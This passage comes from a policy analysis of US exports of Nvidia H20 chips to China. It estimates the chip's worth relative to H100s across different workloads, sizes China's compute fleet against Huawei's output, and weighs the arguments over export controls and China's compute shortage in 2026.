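That figure comes from mathematics problems, which need long answers and therefore a lot of decode. Agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and reads the result of each, need more prefill. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared six H20s with two H800s on both kinds of task. The H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time on mathematics, but on a game with many turns the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Each H20 was therefore worth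 0.42 to 0.68 of an H800 on mathematics and as little as 0.18 on the game.

Gao and colleagues also tested training on a mixture of agent tasks. They used 32 H800s for the updates and varied the chips that generated attempts. Using 208 H20s was slower than using 72 H800s. But replacing eight of the 72 H800s with 24 H20s to handle the decode-heavy tasks made training 12% to 37% faster than with H800s alone. H20s are therefore most useful to a developer that also has faster chips.

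Generation can take up most of a developer's chips. In one of Alibaba's production runs, which used more than 3,000 chips of unspecified types, five chips generated attempts for every chip that updated the model. Other chips can also generate attempts. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes doing so on H800s together with two cheaper chips, whose memory bandwidths were only 0.8 and 1.9 TB/s. Better scheduling raised the output of such mixed groups by up to 48%.

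### The fleet by memory bandwidth

At 4.0 TB/s each, compared with 3.35 TB/s for an H100, 1.5 million H20s have the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count put Huawei's chips at 701,000 H100e, which would be about 925,000 chips if all were Ascend 910Cs. At 3.2 TB/s each, those would have the bandwidth of about 880,000 H100s. In total, China's H20s thus have about a third of the arithmetic speed of its Huawei chips but twice the memory bandwidth.

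ChinaTalk expects Huawei to add 300,000 to 600,000 more 910Cs in 2026, with the bandwidth of 290,000 to 570,000 H100s.

Peak bandwidth can overstate what a chip delivers, just as peak arithmetic speed can. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in decode, reports that H100s used only 32% of their peak bandwidth when several of them ran a model together. The 910C has 96% of the H100's bandwidth, but IFP cites a report that it reaches only about 60% of the H100's inference performance. The measured results for the H20 also imply a wide range of values for the whole fleet:

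| Type of work or measure | One H20, in H100s or H800s | 1.5 million H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Updating small models (Yan and colleagues) | 0.11 | 170,000 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Generating attempts at a many-turn game (Gao and colleagues) | as little as 0.18 | 270,000 |
| Serving DeepSeek models to many users (Ant Group and LMSYS) | about 0.33 | 490,000 |
| Generating attempts at mathematics problems (Gao and colleagues; Yan and colleagues) | 0.42 to 0.95 | 630,000 to 1.4 million |
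| Peak memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 1.8 million |

The 490,000 figure is probably the most realistic for a company that serves many users at low cost. The 1.8 million figure is reasonable only for decode with small batches, where fast responses matter more than cost per token.

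## Whether more H20s would change what Chinese labs can build

The H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 are already in China, so further export decisions affect only the compute that additional chips would add to what China would have anyway.

Nvidia came close to delivering two large batches of H20s in 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million on order when the US government stopped sales in April. In July, when the government promised licences, Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 in stock and had ordered another 300,000 from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to Reuters. Nvidia had probably built much of that stock for the spring order, so adding the two batches would count many chips twice.

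### What another batch would add

The table compares both batches with the H200s that the January 2026 rule could have allowed. In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put the maximum at about 890,000 chips, because the rule caps exports at half of American sales.

| Batch | H100e | Relative to China's installed stock, April 2026 | Relative to xAI's chips, end of 2025 | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
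|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million H20s on order, April 2025 | 195,000 | 11% | 35% | 1.55 million |
| 0.9 to 1 million H20s in stock or ordered, July 2025 | 135,000 to 150,000 | 7% to 8% | 25% to 27% | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| 890,000 H200s | 890,000 | 49% | 162% | 1.3 million |

China's stock of AI compute was much smaller when the spring order stopped. By ChinaTalk's estimates, legal imports and chips smuggled before 2025 came to about 600,000 H100e, and Chinese-made chips probably added 100,000 to 300,000. Filling the order then would have raised China's installed compute by about a quarter.

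The whole order roughly equalled the arithmetic speed of Colossus, xAI's data centre and the largest AI cluster at the time. IFP described the order as over six times the size of Colossus, which is true of the number of chips. Three companies would have shared the order, and an equal split would have given each about 65,000 H100e.

The H200s would have added 4.6 times as much arithmetic speed as the spring order, but about 18% less memory bandwidth. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's newer Colossus 2 had in March 2026. Matching the arithmetic speed of those H200s would take 1.9 million H20s, more than Nvidia ever sold.

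IAPS also calculated that the full 890,000 would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline seems to be the compute China would otherwise have added during the year, roughly 350,000 H100e. It can't be the installed stock, because ChinaTalk's figure for that is about twice 890,000 H100e. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output alone at 880,000, so the H200s would have about doubled the year's supply. That is still a far bigger change than any batch of H20s could make.

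### Is the chip too weak to matter?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales to China again by describing the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025), he also said the sales were part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, so the chip's weakness was not the only reason for allowing them.

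ChinaTalk reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in an April 2026 podcast interview that China already had enough compute to build frontier AI. He argued that AI is a parallel computing problem, so a country with cheap energy can use four or ten times as many weaker chips.

The H20 falls within that range, since 6.7 of them match one H100 in arithmetic speed. Huang is right about a model like DeepSeek-V3, because 10,000 H20s could finish the training run in a few months. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that the compute in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A training run two years of that growth beyond DeepSeek-V3's would need about 176,000 H20s working together for 78 days. No public evidence shows that any Chinese company has such a cluster.

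Opponents of the sales replied that training was the wrong way to judge the H20. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), 20 national security specialists argued that inference had produced the latest gains in reasoning models and that the H20 outperformed the H100 at inference. They expected China's next generation of frontier AI to depend on the chip.

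The letter adds little independent evidence on performance, because its comparison comes from IFP's April report, and Tim Fist, who co-wrote that report, also signed the letter. If an H20 is worth about a third of an H100 when serving many users, the blocked order would have matched about 430,000 H100s at that task. That is well short of what the signatories implied, but more than double the order's rating in H100e. Developers could have used the chips to generate training data as well as to serve customers.

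John Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. The H20 did have more memory bandwidth than any Chinese chip, but Huawei's Ascend 910C has a much higher rated arithmetic speed. The 910C would also outperform the H20 for busy services if it reaches 60% of an H100's performance, the figure McGuire attributes to DeepSeek researchers. Moolenaar's claim therefore holds for only some kinds of work, though Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to meet demand.

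### Could China get the compute elsewhere?

The case for blocking H20s is weaker if Chinese companies would buy Huawei chips instead. US export rules allow for such "foreign availability", which exists when a country can get a comparable item from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make a control ineffective. IFP argued in April 2025 that Huawei could not supply enough chips to meet this test, because it had components for only about a million 910Cs.

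The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for that year will consist of:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM;
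- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with Chinese-made HBM;
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, with smuggled HBM.

At their rated speeds, these chips together have the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. The blocked H20 order had about a third more memory bandwidth than that, but only 22% of the arithmetic speed of Huawei's output for the year.

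Because memory limits Huawei's production, extra H20s would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei chips. IFP made this argument about the H200 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), and it applies at least as well to the H20. Nvidia and Huawei chips might also complement each other, since Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where its low bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s matters less, while the H20 is best at decode. However, splitting one service across both would take considerable software work.

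This argument will probably weaken. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Huawei could ship chips with the combined memory bandwidth of 2.8 million H100s using only Chinese-made HBM, up from 0.3 million in 2026. H20s that were hard to replace in 2025 would then be much easier to replace.

Smuggling and offshore cloud are harder to judge as substitutes for the H20. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is 312,000 H100e, well above the 195,000 in the blocked order. But smugglers deal mainly in faster chips, which Chinese developers would have wanted even with a full supply of H20s. Renting offshore is a more direct substitute, since a company that can't buy an H20 can run the same service on a rented chip. The November 2026 rule now restricts offshore renting.

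Chinese companies also have limited budgets. According to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to raise AI infrastructure spending by 103% in 2026, which implies they spent about $68 billion in 2025. The $16 billion H20 order equaled nearly a quarter of that. If a company's budget runs out before the supply of chips does, each H20 it buys displaces some other purchase.

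Rhodium's Logan Wright thinks financing will probably matter more than chips in the long run. DeepSeek's chief executive had earlier said that money had never been a problem for his company, but chip bans were. Both could be right, since DeepSeek was small and well funded, while the large companies now have to pay for data centres while earning little from AI. The size of the H20 order suggests that chips were the tighter limit in 2025.

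### Huawei's customers

Supporters of exports also argue that every Nvidia sale takes a customer from Huawei. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lutnick had argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

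IFP replied that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips whatever Washington did, through procurement requirements and restrictions on foreign chips. Events have largely supported this. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but deliveries were still negligible in July, even as Washington licensed more buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August Beijing let in a limited number. Each buyer's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

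Beijing's restrictions went further than even critics of the exports expected. In December 2025, IFP thought Chinese companies would buy large numbers of H200s because China had no rival chip and had not restricted the H200. McGuire thought the refusal of H20s was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. When better chips became available, Beijing restricted those too. Protecting Huawei now seems the simpler explanation, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells.

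Still, Beijing's protection of Huawei suggests that Nvidia's sales do it some harm. That harm is more likely to come from slower software improvement than from lost revenue, since Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. According to Epoch AI, developers who work on Huawei's chips expose faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Huawei needs this help. Its own engineers could not get a training run of DeepSeek's R2 model to finish on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

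The H20 competes directly with Huawei's chips for inference. Epoch AI reported in July 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run inference on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. A large supply of H20s would have given them less reason to move inference to Huawei. Exports might therefore have slowed Huawei's software development a little, but that benefit to the United States would have been gradual and uncertain, while China would have received the compute immediately.

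### Total compute or the best chips

Policymakers also disagree about whether to limit China's total compute or its access to the best chips. In December 2025, Moolenaar proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of American capacity to prevent "death by a thousand sub‐threshold chips".

Such a cap would probably have ruled out H20 sales altogether. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI put the world total at 20 million H100e in April 2026, so the United States would have 15 million and China's limit would be 1.5 million. China already had about 1.8 million installed.

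ChinaTalk objected that total compute leaves out the differences that matter most. It imagined two countries, each with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, nearly all of them weaker, including many H20s. ChinaTalk argued that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models, because older chips lack circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and have less memory bandwidth, and because spreading the work over more chips means more waiting for data.

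The point about memory does not apply to the H20, whose strength is its memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's other two points do apply, and the last is a serious problem for large training runs. It matters less for reinforcement learning, which developers can split between data centres. A country with many H20s would therefore struggle to train a very large model from scratch, but could much more easily improve and run one.

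IFP argues that a country's total compute also matters, because a larger stock lets it support more AI companies, run more experiments and give models more time to reason. Total inference compute becomes even more important if AI systems speed up AI research. H20s would help with all of these except the largest experiments.

Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act of April 2026, drops the aggregate cap. It would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips that China can make at scale. Whether the H20 would qualify depends on the measure of performance. It would qualify easily on arithmetic speed, where it is far below Huawei's best chips, but not on memory bandwidth, where it has 125% of the 910C's. That would change once China could make the 950DT at scale, because that chip matches the H20's 4 TB/s.

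### Competition with American buyers

The signatories of the July 2025 letter also objected that "more chips for China means fewer chips for the U.S." IFP had made the same point about the spring order, because Nvidia could use the manufacturing capacity to make H100s or newer chips instead.

This was a weak objection to selling H20s that already existed. TSMC had used the capacity to make them, and the charge Nvidia took on its H20s shows that it did not expect to sell most of the affected stock elsewhere. Nvidia later sold only a small part of that stock to a customer outside China.

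The objection is much stronger for new production. An H20's die is the same size as an H100's, so it uses roughly as much manufacturing capacity, but the H20 is far slower at arithmetic. The 300,000 chips that Nvidia ordered in July 2025 would have given China 45,000 H100e and used capacity for up to 300,000 H100s. The order would displace fewer H100s if Nvidia makes some H20s from dies too flawed for an H100.

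IFP reached a similar conclusion about the H200 in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). It found weak public evidence that selling existing stock would leave fewer chips for American customers, whose purchases of new Hopper chips had fallen sharply, but strong evidence that new production would. Every 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, which use the same memory, depriving American buyers of 1.7 times the computing power that China gained. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March 2026, it reportedly moved the capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers.

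### After the sales stopped

Chinese developers have reported a shortage of compute ever since. DeepSeek called it a major constraint in its December 2025 paper on V3.2, according to McGuire. A writer who visited several Chinese labs in spring 2026 also got the impression that compute was short, and cited an estimate that OpenAI had about as much compute as China's whole AI industry (Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*).

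Signs of a compute shortage became more concrete in November 2026. DeepSeek's users began to run into chat limits on 15 November, and *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis in the financial magazine Caixin of how labs sustain growth when compute is short, described an industry-wide slowdown in new models. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, Tencent announced a delay to its next model, and Alibaba expected its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and not recover its earlier pace until 2028. These reports are strong evidence against Huang's claim that China has enough compute. Companies have a motive to blame chips for their delays, but DeepSeek would be unlikely to limit its users' chats if it had spare capacity.

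Even so, the best Chinese models remain close to the American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

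The shortage and the gap don't show what the missing H20s would have changed. The chips already in China kept working, and better software more than doubled what some of them could do. Huawei's output grew and smuggling continued. From July 2025, Beijing's policy also kept H20s out, so American controls were not the only reason they were missing. The worst reports came 19 months after regular sales ended, in the same month as the new limits on offshore cloud. American labs were also cracking down on methods that Chinese developers had used to build their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

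If frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a one-time 25% increase equals slightly less than two months of growth. If each H20 counts as a third of an H100, the spring order is an increase of about 40%, or nearly three months of growth. Both figures are rough and probably too high, because they assume that Chinese labs would have used the extra compute to build models rather than serve customers. An effect of that size would matter in a race this close, but it is smaller than the difference between Raschka's and Epoch AI's estimates of the gap.
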